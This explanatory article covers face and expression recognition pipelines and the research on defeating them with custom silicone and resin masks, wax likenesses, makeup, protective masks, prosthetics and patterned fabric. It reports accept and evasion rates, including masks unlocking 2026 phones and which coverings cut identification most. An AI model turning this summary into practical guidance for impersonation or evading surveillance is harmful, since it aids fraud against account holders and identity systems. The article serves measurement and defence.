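# Physical masks, prosthetics and makeup against face and expression recognition

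## How do face and expression recognition work, and what counts as defeating them?

Face recognition software compares face images to check whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, banks use it to match a new customer to an identity document, border gates use it to match a traveller to a passport, and police use it to search photo collections for an unknown suspect. Expression recognition software classifies what a face is doing, such as smiling or frowning, regardless of whose face it is. Both work from camera images, so a person can interfere with both by changing what the camera sees. A silicone mask, a prosthetic nose, makeup or a printed pattern can cause a system to accept the wearer as somebody else, miss the wearer in a search, or report the wrong expression.

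Research on recognising people by their faces goes back to the 1960s. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) notes that most of it aimed to improve accuracy, and that attacks were studied much less until recently. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) dates the first public collection of printed-photo attacks to 2010 and the first collection of silicone-mask videos from uncontrolled settings to 2017.

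### From camera image to embedding

A face recogniser works in stages, and an attack can take effect at any of them. The first stage, detection, finds each face in the frame and draws a box round it. Classical methods remain in use, but *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) names two neural networks, MTCNN and RetinaFace, as leading detectors. If the detector finds no face, the later stages, including comparison, don't run, and the person goes unrecognised. *CipherFace* (2025) cites research that attributes up to 42% of a system's overall performance to detection and another 6% to alignment, the next stage.

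To align a face, the software locates a few landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, scales and crops the image so that these points fall in standard positions. This makes the crops of a slightly tilted head and an upright one roughly comparable. The crowd-monitoring system in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026) produces a square of 112 by 112 pixels and rescales its colour values to a standard mean and spread.

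A neural network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers, often 512 of them. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) describes how a surveillance image of about two million pixel values is reduced to five landmarks, then an aligned crop of 12,544 pixels, then 512 numbers and finally a single score.

Developers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until photographs of the same person produce similar embeddings and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. FaceNet, an influential early model, was trained to keep a minimum gap between same-person and different-person distances. ArcFace, which many current systems use, applies a similar margin to the angles between embeddings. No single number in an embedding represents the length of the nose or the colour of the eyes, so nobody can tell just by reading an embedding why two faces came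 out alike.

Da Hora builds a political argument on this, that institutions come to treat closeness between such lists as identity itself, and that the person concerned has no way to contest it. Physical attacks are possible because the system compares lists of numbers. An attacker has to change the list, whatever the result looks like to a bystander.

### Comparison and the match threshold

To compare two faces, many current systems compute the cosine similarity of their embeddings, x and y. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a surveillance system, gives the usual formula:

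S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out the lengths of the lists, treated as arrows in 512-dimensional space, so the score depends only on the angle between them. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Some systems compute a distance instead, where a smaller number means a closer resemblance.

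The system declares a match when the score passes the match threshold, which its owner chooses. *City Sentinel* uses 0.35 and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* uses 0.72, although both build on ArcFace. The Drishti developers chose their threshold using 200 test pairs. At that threshold, 93% of the declared matches were correct and the system found 81% of the true matches. Algorithms from different companies may use entirely different scales. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares photographs of John Lennon taken some years apart. One recent algorithm scores them at 6803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both scores are strong matches. A mask's score of 0.6 therefore means little without the threshold of the system that produced it.

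### Verification, search and their errors

In verification, or one-to-one comparison, the user claims an identity and the system compares the live face with that person's stored photograph. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes identification, or one-to-many search, in which the system compares one face with a whole gallery and ranks the entries by similarity. According to Grother, a police investigator may take a fixed number of top candidates, whatever their scores, and compare them by eye, while an automatic system returns only candidates scoring above a threshold and acts on them without human review.

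The false match rate is the share of comparisons between images of different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that fall below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and increases the false non-match rate. For searches, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) calls the corresponding rates the false positive identification rate and the false negative identification rate.

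The same error rate produces more false matches in a larger gallery. One false match in a million comparisons is negligible for a phone, but a search of 12 million photographs at that rate would return about a dozen wrong people on average. A system that automatically searches a large gallery therefore needs a strict threshold, which makes impersonation harder and evasion easier.

The false match rate also covers only ordinary strangers who aren't trying to look like anyone else, so it can't be used to estimate how often a person wearing a mask modelled on the account holder would be accepted. Measuring that requires a separate test with masks.

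Some invented scores show the two ways to defeat a recogniser. Suppose that the match threshold is 0.40.

| Comparison | Score | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine user against their own photograph | 0.65 | Match | Correct |
| A person in a mask of the target against the target's photograph | 0.48 | Match | Impersonation succeeds |
| A disguised person against their own photograph | 0.22 | No match | Evasion succeeds |

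The mask scores 0.17 lower than the real person but still passes, because the system's threshold is only 0.40. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would stop this mask, but it would also reject a genuine user who scores 0.45 in poor light. Lowering it to 0.20 would catch the disguised person, but would produce many more false matches and make it easier to fool the system with a mask.

The disguise may also fail against an investigator's search. With no threshold, the wearer's own photograph still appears on the candidate list if few enough strangers score above 0.22. That may well happen in a small gallery, but in a gallery of millions, enough strangers will probably score higher to push the photograph off the list. A claim of successful evasion therefore needs to state the gallery size and either the threshold or the list length.

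### Expression recognition

Expression software usually begins with the same detection and alignment as identity recognition. Its training must then separate smiling faces from frowning ones regardless of whose they are, whereas identity training gives a person's smiling and frowning photographs similar representations.

Expression recognition systems commonly either report action units or skip that step and directly assign a label such as "happy" or "angry". Action units are the elementary facial movements in a coding scheme that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. In action unit 12, for instance, the lip corners rise, and in action unit 4 the brows lower.

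Neither output measures a feeling. People smile out of politeness or embarrassment, scowl while concentrating, and feel sad with a still face. A "happy" label means that the image resembles images that human annotators called happy. The fair test of a covering therefore compares the software's output with and without it while the wearer makes the same facial movement. A mismatch between the output and the wearer's mood doesn't show that the covering worked, because the two can also differ on a bare face.

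### Presentation attacks

The standard vocabulary for attacks on identity systems comes from ISO/IEC 30107, a series of international standards on biometrics. Its testing part, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". In a bona fide presentation, a person uses the system as its policy intends. The attack instrument is whatever the attacker presents, such as a printed photograph, a silicone mask, or the attacker's own altered face.

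In an impersonation attack, the wearer tries to make the system accept them as a particular other person. In an evasion attack, also called concealment or obfuscation, the wearer tries to stop the system from recognising them. Grother describes the impersonator as trying to maximise similarity to someone else, and the evader as trying to minimise similarity to their own earlier photograph. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) gives two typical reasons for evasion, which are to escape a watchlist or to enrol a second time under another name. It also points out that an impersonator is always evading as well, since looking like someone else means not looking like oneself. However, a disguise can hide its wearer without resembling anyone in the gallery.

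The definition depends on the wearer's intent, which a camera cannot record. A surgical mask looks the same whether it is worn to prevent infection or to avoid recognition, and Ngan and colleagues included protective masks among the evasion attacks in their test. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, observes that genuine users wear makeup too, and that checking for a living person does not help because an attacker wearing makeup is also alive. This is a reason to prefer the term presentation attack detection (PAD) to the popular "liveness detection". Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues treat liveness checks, which look for signs such as involuntary movement, as a subset of PAD.

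### How PAD errors are counted

Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the part of a system that checks whether the face in front of the camera is real and unaltered. Its decision is separate from the recogniser's and has its own two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector classifies as real faces. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it classifies as attacks.

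In the test by Ngan and colleagues, each detector gave every image a score from −1, certainly genuine, to +1, certainly an attack. For a PAD threshold T, the rates are:

BPCER(T) = genuine presentations scoring T or more / all genuine presentations

APCER(T) = attacks scoring below T / all attacks

Take ten genuine users with the invented scores −0.9, −0.8, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and ten masks with the scores −0.3, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The detector stays the same and only the threshold moves:

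| PAD threshold | Attacks missed (APCER) | Genuine users flagged (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 30% | 0% |
| −0.10 | 10% | 20% |
| −0.35 | 0% | 30% |

Because the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold brings both rates to zero, and the right setting depends on the consequences of each error. Ngan and colleagues give two examples. At automated border gates, large numbers of honest travellers pass through and each false alarm takes up staff time, so they hold BPCER at 1% and report APCER. For access to a bank account, where a missed attack is expensive, they hold APCER at 1% and report BPCER. Busch recommends reporting BPCER at a fixed APCER and warns against using the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. An APCER is nearly useless without its BPCER, since a detector that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero.

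Averages across different attack instruments can be just as misleading. ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems tested against ten types of instrument. One detects nine types every time and never detects the tenth, for an average of 90%. The other detects 85% of attacks of every type. The first system is less secure, despite its higher average, if an attacker can find out about the tenth type and use it every time. The standard therefore has testers calculate APCER separately for each type. It also cautions that a tester with more skill or better materials might get a higher APCER with the same type of instrument, so a low APCER for one type of mask doesn't guarantee that the system will detect another mask of that type.

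A mask that gets past the detector still has to match the target. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks that pass the whole system. Suppose an impersonator makes 100 attempts. If the detector lets 20 through and the recogniser matches 12 of those to the target, APCER is 20% and IAPAR is 12%. Older papers report a closely related figure, the impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR). ISO/IEC also defines a rate for evasion in searches, which is the share of attempts where the wearer's own identity is missing from the results.

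### Before the lens and after it

All these definitions concern what happens in front of the camera. Singh and colleagues call an attack physical if it changes the face before the camera records it, and digital if it changes the image afterwards. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a video injection attack, in which software that imitates a camera replaces the real one and feeds the system a prepared video or a live face swap. The same fake video is a presentation attack if it is played on a tablet held up to the lens, and an injection attack if it is sent through a virtual camera.

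Physical attacks are easier to attempt than injection attacks because the attacker needs no access to the system's inner workings, as Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues stress. Injection attacks require different defences, closer to ordinary computer security, and fall outside the study of masks and makeup. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments, because pasting a mask or a computed pattern into an image file tests the recogniser but not whether the design still works when printed, under room lighting and on a turning head.

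## Can a full-face mask pass as another person?

Masks modelled on a particular person have passed as that person in several published tests. Their success rate ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the mask, the recogniser and the match threshold. Most of the measurements date from 2013 to 2019. Each used five to 17 masks, and most of the tested systems had no presentation attack detection (PAD). In an August 2026 test on current phones and tablets, masks succeeded in 37% to 83% of attempts.

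### Masks with and without a target

A mask must portray a real person to impersonate them. A generic mask, such as the face of an invented old man, can only hide the wearer's identity.

Agarwal, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Face Presentation Attack with Latex Masks in Multispectral Videos*, filmed ten people with bare faces and in ten generic masks, seven of latex and three of printed card. A commercial recogniser then compared each video with a bare-faced video of the wearer. On bare faces, its equal error rate was 10.0%, meaning that at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches were equally common, it accepted 90% of genuine users. On masked faces, the equal error rate was 44.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

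The masks therefore hid their wearers well, but there was nobody to impersonate, so there is no accept rate for impersonation. The figure also combines latex and card masks, so it doesn't show how well each type hid its wearers.

### Shape, skin, eyes and movement

Rigid resin or plaster masks keep their shape on any wearer and can reproduce the target's nose and cheekbones, but the mouth doesn't move, and the eye openings leave an edge around the wearer's own eyes. Agarwal and colleagues report that latex, which is soft, adapts to the wearer's face and lets the mouth move in a lifelike way. Some of their masks also had wrinkles and facial hair. The softness probably makes a precise likeness harder, because the wearer's own proportions affect the result. The same should apply to the nylon masks covered in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), which follow the shape of the head underneath.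 Custom silicone masks also flex, but they are modelled on the target's face and have hand-finished eyebrows and skin colouring.

Movement seems to have little effect on the recogniser itself. *Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks* (Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel, 2018) compared silicone masks worn by people with the same masks on stands with glass eyes. One neural network accepted 20.4% of the worn masks and 27.5% of those on stands, while another accepted 44.4% and 37.3% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. A mouth that opens convincingly doesn't help fool a recogniser that compares still images, but it might help fool a guard or PAD software that looks for movement.

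### Rigid masks

*Spoofing in 2D Face Recognition with 3D Masks and Anti-spoofing with Kinect* (Erdogmus and Marcel, 2013) introduced the 3D Mask Attack Database (3DMAD), the first public collection of mask attacks. It contains videos of 17 people and of a hard resin mask of each. The mask shapes are approximate because software estimated them from three photographs of each person. One person wore all the masks, facing the camera in even light against a plain background.

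Erdogmus and Marcel used a statistical recogniser from before deep learning, called inter-session variability modelling (ISV). They set its threshold at the equal error rate for five people, then tested it with masks of five others. It accepted 65.70% of the mask attempts, against 1.06% of attempts by ordinary strangers. They did not report how often it accepted genuine users in that test.

Masks vary so much that an average from five of them is unreliable. A year later, Erdogmus and Marcel (2014), in *Spoofing Face Recognition with 3D Masks*, tested all 17 individually with several algorithms. Success rates ranged from 0% to 98.4%, depending on the mask and the algorithm. With ISV, one mask succeeded 96.68% of the time on ordinary images but only 7.52% of the time on depth maps, which record each point's distance from the camera. The mask evidently resembled the target much more closely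 in surface appearance than in shape.

The 2014 experiments also covered 16 masks from an older private collection, printed from 3D scans of the targets' faces. A simple algorithm that compares local texture accepted 59.94% of these masks and 28.04% of the 3DMAD masks. At the same thresholds, it accepted about 93% of genuine users in the older collection and 95% in 3DMAD. The scanned masks' more accurate shape probably explains part of the gap, but the collections differ in other ways too. The scanned masks had no eye holes, and the collection's makers recorded masks and real faces in a single session, so the pictures shared lighting and equipment.

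When Erdogmus and Marcel cropped the images of the scanned masks differently, the accept rate rose from 51.27% to 59.94%, while errors in comparing people without masks hardly changed. They attribute the rise to how much of the mask's edge remained in the picture.

There are no comparable figures for plaster masks. Erdogmus and Marcel describe an earlier collection of 20 masks, four of them plaster, but none of the 20 portrayed a real person, so its makers could only measure how well software detected the masks.

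### Why a recogniser overlooks the difference

A face recogniser has to accept its owner after a haircut, in bad light or five years later, so it is trained on photographs of the same person that differ in these ways. It learns to discount unusually smooth skin, which could come from soft light or makeup, and slightly wrong proportions, which could come from the angle of the head. A mask differs from its target in much the same ways. Training does penalise the network for confusing two people, but an ordinary collection of photographs contains no masks marked as impostors, so it doesn't train the network to distinguish a person from a copy of that person.

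ISV makes the mechanism explicit. In simplified form, it treats the measurements from any picture as a sum:

measured face = average face + session effect + personal part

The algorithm uses repeated pictures of the same people to estimate how faces typically change between sessions, then removes that variation. If a mask differs from its target in the same ways that real faces change between sessions, the algorithm also removes much of that difference.

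The 2014 experiments fit this explanation. In general, the more accurate algorithms in that study were also more vulnerable to masks. Averaged over the runs, ISV had an equal error rate of 0.05% on ordinary images, compared with 4.92% for the texture algorithm. But one of the masks succeeded on 76.32% of attempts against ISV and only 4.44% against the texture algorithm.

An algorithm that often fails to recognize a person's real face may also reject a mask of that person. One algorithm for 3D shapes rejected a certain person's real face 32.52% of the time and accepted the mask in 4.04% of attempts. A different 3D algorithm rejected the same person's real face 8.84% of the time and accepted the mask in 40.76% of attempts.

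In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) reviewed tests with printed photographs and replayed videos and also concluded that better recognisers seem easier to attack. In one extreme case they report, two recognisers accepted about 99% of attacks that used the target's face printed on a T-shirt. The attacker had to hide their real face but needed nothing that resembled a head.

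More accurate networks are not always more vulnerable to masks. Among the three deep networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, the one with the fewest ordinary errors also accepted the fewest masks. A better network tolerates more variation in one person's appearance, but it also separates different people more sharply, so it may reject a mediocre mask. The threshold for accepting a match matters at least as much.

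### Silicone masks and the choice of threshold

The 2018 test used six silicone masks, each made to look like a volunteer who cooperated in making it, which an attacker's target usually wouldn't do. Two people took turns wearing each mask. The dataset page from Idiap, the Swiss research institute behind the study, lists 108 videos of worn masks and 51 of masks on stands, in four lighting set-ups. The recognisers used the colour images, but the team also tried using a thermal camera to detect the masks.

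Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the equal error threshold for each network from the same recordings they used for the test. At those thresholds, FaceNet accepted 22.6% of the mask presentations, LightCNN 42.1% and VGG-Face 57.9%. The 95% confidence interval for FaceNet runs from 16.4% to 29.9%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the 159 videos as independent, even though they show only six masks.

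LightCNN accepted 48.7% of the masks under ceiling lights but 27.5% when a single lamp lit the face from the left. The least successful individual attacks all occurred under that lamp, but each condition had only about 40 videos and the intervals overlap.

FaceNet's result depends heavily on the threshold. It made no errors on real faces, so the scores of genuine users and strangers did not overlap, and any threshold in the gap between them would have separated the two groups perfectly. Most mask scores fell in that gap, so a threshold closer to the genuine users' scores would have rejected more masks without rejecting any genuine users.

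In *Custom silicone Face Masks*, Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) photographed eight custom masks with three smartphones and tested the images on two commercial face recognition systems, VeriLook and FaceVACS. At the vendors' thresholds meant to accept one stranger in 1,000, the systems accepted between 3.31% and 28.20% of the mask images, depending on the system and the phone. At the thresholds meant to accept one stranger in 10,000, they accepted none. The systems rejected no genuine users at either setting.

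| Test | Masks of real targets | Recogniser | Threshold | Masks accepted | Genuine users accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdogmus and Marcel, 2013 | 5 rigid | ISV | Equal error rate, set on other people | 65.7% | Not reported |
| Erdogmus and Marcel, 2014 | 17 rigid, from photographs | Texture comparison | Equal error rate, set on other people | 28.0% | About 95% |
| Erdogmus and Marcel, 2014 | 16 rigid, from scans | Texture comparison | Equal error rate, set on the test data | 59.9% | About 93% |
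| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2018 | 6 silicone | FaceNet | Equal error rate, set on the test data | 22.6% | 100% |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2018 | 6 silicone | LightCNN | Equal error rate, set on the test data | 42.1% | 96.4% |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2018 | 6 silicone | VGG-Face | Equal error rate, set on the test data | 57.9% | 96.4% |
| Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019 | 8 silicone | VeriLook | 1 stranger in 1,000 | 10.1–28.2% | 100% |
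| Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019 | 8 silicone | FaceVACS | 1 stranger in 1,000 | 3.3–20.5% | 100% |
| Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019 | 8 silicone | Both | 1 stranger in 10,000 | 0% | 100% |

The academic systems in the table were tested at much looser thresholds than the commercial ones, so the table doesn't show that commercial software is better at resisting masks. At their equal error thresholds, which are too loose for a bank login or border gate, LightCNN and VGG-Face accepted 3.0% and 4.2% of strangers, compared with 0.1% at the vendors' looser setting.

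The zero in the last row comes from only eight masks, so at the usual 95% confidence level, up to 31% of similar masks could still succeed. The masks sat on stands with artificial eyes, and Ramachandra and colleagues call for tests with worn masks and with better concealment around the eyes. The genuine users posed for well-lit portraits indoors, and a strict threshold would start to reject some of them in worse pictures.

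### Wax figures as a test of likeness

Silicone masks might fail because the recogniser reacts to artificial skin, or because they don't look enough like their targets. Wax figures help to separate these explanations, since museums employ skilled sculptors to get the likeness right. Jia, Li and colleagues (2019) collected 2,300 pairs of online photographs for *Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing with Wax Figure Faces*. Each pair shows one of 745 celebrities and a wax figure of that person.

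At the developers' recommended thresholds, OpenFace matched 95.26% of the figures to the real person, Face++ matched 94.30% and VeriLook matched 81.75%. The OpenFace and Face++ rates were close to their rates for two photographs of the real celebrity. Match rates were a little higher when the figure and celebrity appeared in the same photograph, often with the same pose and expression. For example, OpenFace matched 96.85% of those pairs and 93.20% of pairs from separate photographs.

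VeriLook's threshold was again one false match in 1,000, the setting at which it had accepted only 10% to 28% of the silicone masks. The comparison is rough because the photographs, and perhaps the software versions, differed. Still, a gap this large suggests that the masks were rejected because they were poor likenesses, and that artificial skin did little to prevent a match. Earlier tests cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest this, since their three networks accepted 97.0% to 99.9% of printed photographs and replayed videos of the target, far more than they accepted of the masks.

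The wax results are best read as an estimate of what a nearly perfect mask could achieve against a recogniser with no PAD. They come from matching photographs, not from live attacks, and a wax head can't be worn.

### Phones, tablets and recognisers in 2026

Even if a flat photograph fools the recogniser more often than an expensive mask does, an attacker has a reason to use a mask, because presentation attack detection (PAD) is better at catching flat objects. In the most recent test, reported in *UiAs*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) enrolled a genuine user on phones and tablets from four unnamed manufacturers. Another participant then put on a mask of that user and made 30 attempts on each device. Flat attacks failed on every device, but the mask succeeded in 36.67%, 63.33% and 83.33% of attempts on phones from three manufacturers, and in 73.33% of attempts on tablets from the fourth.

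Unlike the older figures, these cover the complete system, including whatever check stopped the photographs, so they are closer to an IAPAR than to a recogniser's match rate. Phones also usually allow several tries. If the attempts were independent, even the most resistant phones would accept the mask at least once in three tries about 75% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested four openly available recognisers. ArcFace accepted 95.61% of the mask attacks, GhostFaceNet 92.34%, AdaFace 86.21% and FaceNet 56.32%. These rates are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues give neither the thresholds nor the accept rates for genuine users, and a loose enough threshold would let almost any mask through. They also report that flat attacks failed against FaceNet and AdaFace, although neither includes PAD and FaceNet had accepted 99.9% of flat attacks in the earlier tests. Either the threshold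 was much stricter this time or the flat images were poor, but the paper doesn't show which. The figures are good evidence that masks can still match on current recognisers, but they aren't a good basis for ranking the recognisers.

The number of masks is an even bigger limitation. Chen and colleagues describe only one silicone mask of a specific person, a portrait of one of the authors. Thirty attempts with one mask show how reliably that mask works on a given phone, but not how many masks of other people would work. The 2014 results, with success rates from 0% to 98.4%, suggest that success could vary greatly between masks. Each customised mask cost about $2,000, roughly half the price in the 2018 study, but a test with 100 targets would still cost $200,000, which helps to explain why there are so few measurements. The April 2026 review by Ibsen and colleagues still relied on the 2019 test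 of eight masks for its figures on commercial software.

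## Can masks, prosthetics and makeup hide the wearer's identity?

Coverings that hide the eyes or the whole face often prevent identification, while ordinary makeup and coverings over the mouth and chin usually don't. Recognisers have improved quickly. In NIST's tests, the best algorithms failed to match about 5% of people in large protective masks in 2020. By the end of 2023, the lowest failure rate on masked faces was 0.6%.

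### Why hiding is easier than passing as someone else

To avoid recognition, a wearer only has to score below the match threshold against their own photograph. A disguise can achieve this by moving the embedding far enough in any direction, whereas an impersonator has to move it towards one particular person. Suppose a disguise made its wearer look like a random stranger, and the threshold let one stranger in 100,000 match. The disguise would hide the wearer from their own record 99,999 times in 100,000, but would match a chosen target only once in 100,000.

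Evading recognition is little use in a one-to-one check. A phone that can't match its owner stays locked, and a border gate that can't match a traveller to a passport sends them to an officer. Evasion helps only where the system acts on a match and ignores everyone else, as a watchlist camera does, or where a person wants to enrol again under another name.

Even there, staff can stop anyone whose face is obviously covered. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to conceal identity in images, treats conspicuousness as a separate limit from technical success, because a covering that defeats the software may still attract suspicion or break the law.

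### Ordinary and stylised makeup

Ordinary makeup changes the face's colour and contrast but not its shape, so detection and alignment work as usual and only the embedding shifts. The shift is usually small, probably because the training photographs show many people both with and without makeup.

In spring 2021, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues tested about 50 disguise ideas on themselves (*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, 2026). They used two older recognisers, VGG-Face and FaceNet, with different cameras, and counted a disguise as successful only if it worked in every configuration. Only one makeup design, made of geometric shapes, succeeded. The others may have failed because makeup emphasises facial features. Petrelli and colleagues contrast this result with the success of makeup computed to exploit a recogniser's weaknesses.

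These trials were informal and don't give a failure rate. The results may also depend on who wore the makeup. In the team's later study, among white participants with bare faces, the hardest person to identify was about eight times harder to identify than the easiest.

The best-known stylised makeup is CV Dazzle, which the artist Adam Harvey introduced in 2010. It combines bold patches of colour with asymmetric hair and is meant to prevent detection.

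CV Dazzle was a response to the Viola–Jones face detector, which was published in 2001 and still widely used at the time. This detector slides a window across the picture and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles within it. In most faces, the eyes are darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose. The detector runs these comparisons in stages and discards the window as soon as it fails one. Dark paint on a normally light area, or hair across one eye, can reverse enough of the expected contrasts to make the detector miss the face.

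Neural detectors such as MTCNN and RetinaFace learn from photographs in which shadows, hair and sunglasses often obscure part of the face, rather than relying on a short list of brightness comparisons, so they can usually find a face from what remains. When Petrelli and colleagues covered participants' faces with thin patterned fabric, MTCNN still found 361 faces in the video frames of 22 people, compared with 394 when the same people were bare-faced. Fabric isn't makeup, but this pattern ran lines across the whole face and barely reduced detection. Stylised makeup could still alter the embedding, which may be how the geometric design worked. A person watching the camera feed can also spot such makeup very easily.

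### Protective face masks

A protective mask affects every stage of face recognition. It leaves less of the face visible for detection. It usually covers the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, three of the five landmarks commonly used for alignment, so the software has to estimate their positions. It also removes information about the lower face from the embedding.

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (July 2020), Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka measured how masks affected 89 face recognition algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. They digitally drew masks on border-crossing photographs and compared these with unmasked photographs from the same people's immigration applications. The full test used 6.2 million images of a million people.

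With the threshold set to accept one stranger in 100,000, the best algorithms failed to match 0.3% of bare faces and about 5% of faces wearing the largest mask, which covered about 70% of the face. Other algorithms that failed on less than 1% of bare faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. For the median algorithm, failures rose about 10-fold with a mask worn below the nose, 25-fold with one at the usual height, and 36-fold with one reaching almost to the eyes.

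Four months later, the same team tested 65 newer algorithms for *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020). The median failure rate on masked faces was about a quarter lower than before the pandemic, and some developers had cut theirs tenfold. Others had made little progress, and a few algorithms that did well on unmasked faces still failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones.

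Neurotechnology, a software vendor, gives more recent figures in *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, which summarises NIST's ongoing test as of December 2023.

| Results published or reviewed | Strangers accepted | Best failure rate, bare faces | Best failure rate, masked faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | About 5% |
| November 2020 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3–0.5% | 2.4–5% |
| December 2023 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.13% | 0.60% |

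The 2023 result is more impressive because the threshold was ten times stricter, which normally increases failures. The size of the improvement is approximate, since the masks tested may have covered different amounts of the face. Still, a protective mask now offers someone facing the camera almost no concealment from the best algorithms.

NIST tests algorithms without seeing how they work, so it can't say exactly what the developers changed. Ngan told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that developers can extract more data from the region around the eyes. In one method that Ngan and colleagues outline, the software could store two sets of features for each unmasked photograph, one from the whole face and one from the eye region. When it detects a mask in a new picture, it would extract features only from the eye region and compare them with the stored eye-region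 set. The software would have less information to compare, but the mask would no longer distort it.

Masks don't help impersonators in the usual case, where only the new picture shows a mask, because the false match rate generally falls slightly. But when both pictures show masks, most algorithms in the November test accepted 10 to 100 times as many strangers at the same threshold. A threshold meant to accept one stranger in 100,000 could therefore accept as many as one in 1,000. This is probably because the masks resemble each other, which makes their wearers look more alike. Algorithms from two developers, Idemia and Pensees, avoided the problem.

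Drawn masks are also easier for the software to handle than real ones. They fit each face neatly and come in a single colour, and the people in NIST's photographs were mostly looking at the camera. A live test at a 2020 technology trial gives some idea of the problems that such images leave out. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*, the camera failed to capture an image in 6% of attempts on bare faces and 14% on masked faces. The algorithm then failed to find the face in another 1% of masked cases, and most of the extra failures happened before the software could compare faces.

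### Prosthetics and false skin

A prosthetic nose, chin or cheek changes the shape of part of the face and leaves the rest bare. Detection should work normally, and alignment should shift only slightly if the piece moves a landmark such as the tip of the nose. The main effect is therefore on the embedding.

The direct evidence is weak. In the 2021 trials, Petrelli and colleagues found that the prosthetics and masks failed because they left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible, whereas every successful disguise hid both. They concluded that the mouth and chin weren't critical for recognition. That result doesn't cover prosthetics that reshape the brow or the bridge of the nose. The team also tried a patterned adhesive film as a second skin, but only on two researchers. They considered it too intrusive for the participants and put its patterns on fabric instead.

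NIST's results make it plausible that changing the lower face has little effect, since the best algorithms can recognise people from the remaining 30% of the face. However, a realistic prosthetic might reduce accuracy more than a protective mask of the same size. Software can detect an obvious mask and ignore the area under it, but if it classifies a false chin as skin, it will include the false shape in the embedding. To settle this, researchers could film the same people with and without each piece and compare both videos with an older photograph.

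Most existing collections of disguises are meant for presentation attack detection (PAD), not for testing how well a disguise hides the wearer's identity. *Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (Fang, Damer and colleagues, 2021) lists the main public PAD collections. The most varied is SiW-M (2019), with 660 genuine videos and 1,630 attack videos of 493 people. Its attacks include five types of 3D mask, three types of makeup and three types of partial covering. CelebA-Spoof (2020) covers 10,177 people but has no makeup category.

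A PAD score doesn't measure whether a recogniser would still identify the person under the makeup, so results on SiW-M are not evasion rates. Fang and colleagues found that ordinary protective masks made seven PAD algorithms much less accurate, which could help someone who combines a mask with another disguise.

### Covering the eyes or the whole face

After the lab trials, Petrelli and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 39 people, who walked towards a camera at face height, as they would at an access gate. Each wore safety goggles, three patterned fabric coverings and several devices that project light. The software compared each sampled frame with one good photograph of every participant, then chose the person it had matched most often.

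The team tested older recognisers in 2023 and newer ones in 2024, using the same videos. They used a statistical model of one leading system from each year to separate the effect of the disguise from the effects of gender and ethnicity. With the 2023 system, FaceNet-512, the line-patterned fabric cut the odds of a correct identification to about 5% of the odds for a bare face. With the 2024 system, QMagFace, designed for difficult images, the fabric cut them to 24%. Goggles had nearly the same effect on both systems, cutting the odds to 24% in 2023 and 25% in 2024.

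That comparison used a gallery of just 39 people. The team then added 3,000 strangers and ran QMagFace again. For the 22 white participants, the share it identified correctly fell sharply, but only when they wore a disguise:

| Covering | 39 people in gallery | About 3,000 people in gallery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| Fabric with crosses | 95% | 68% |
| Fabric with blobs | 71% | 30% |
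| Fabric with lines | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 50% | 24% |

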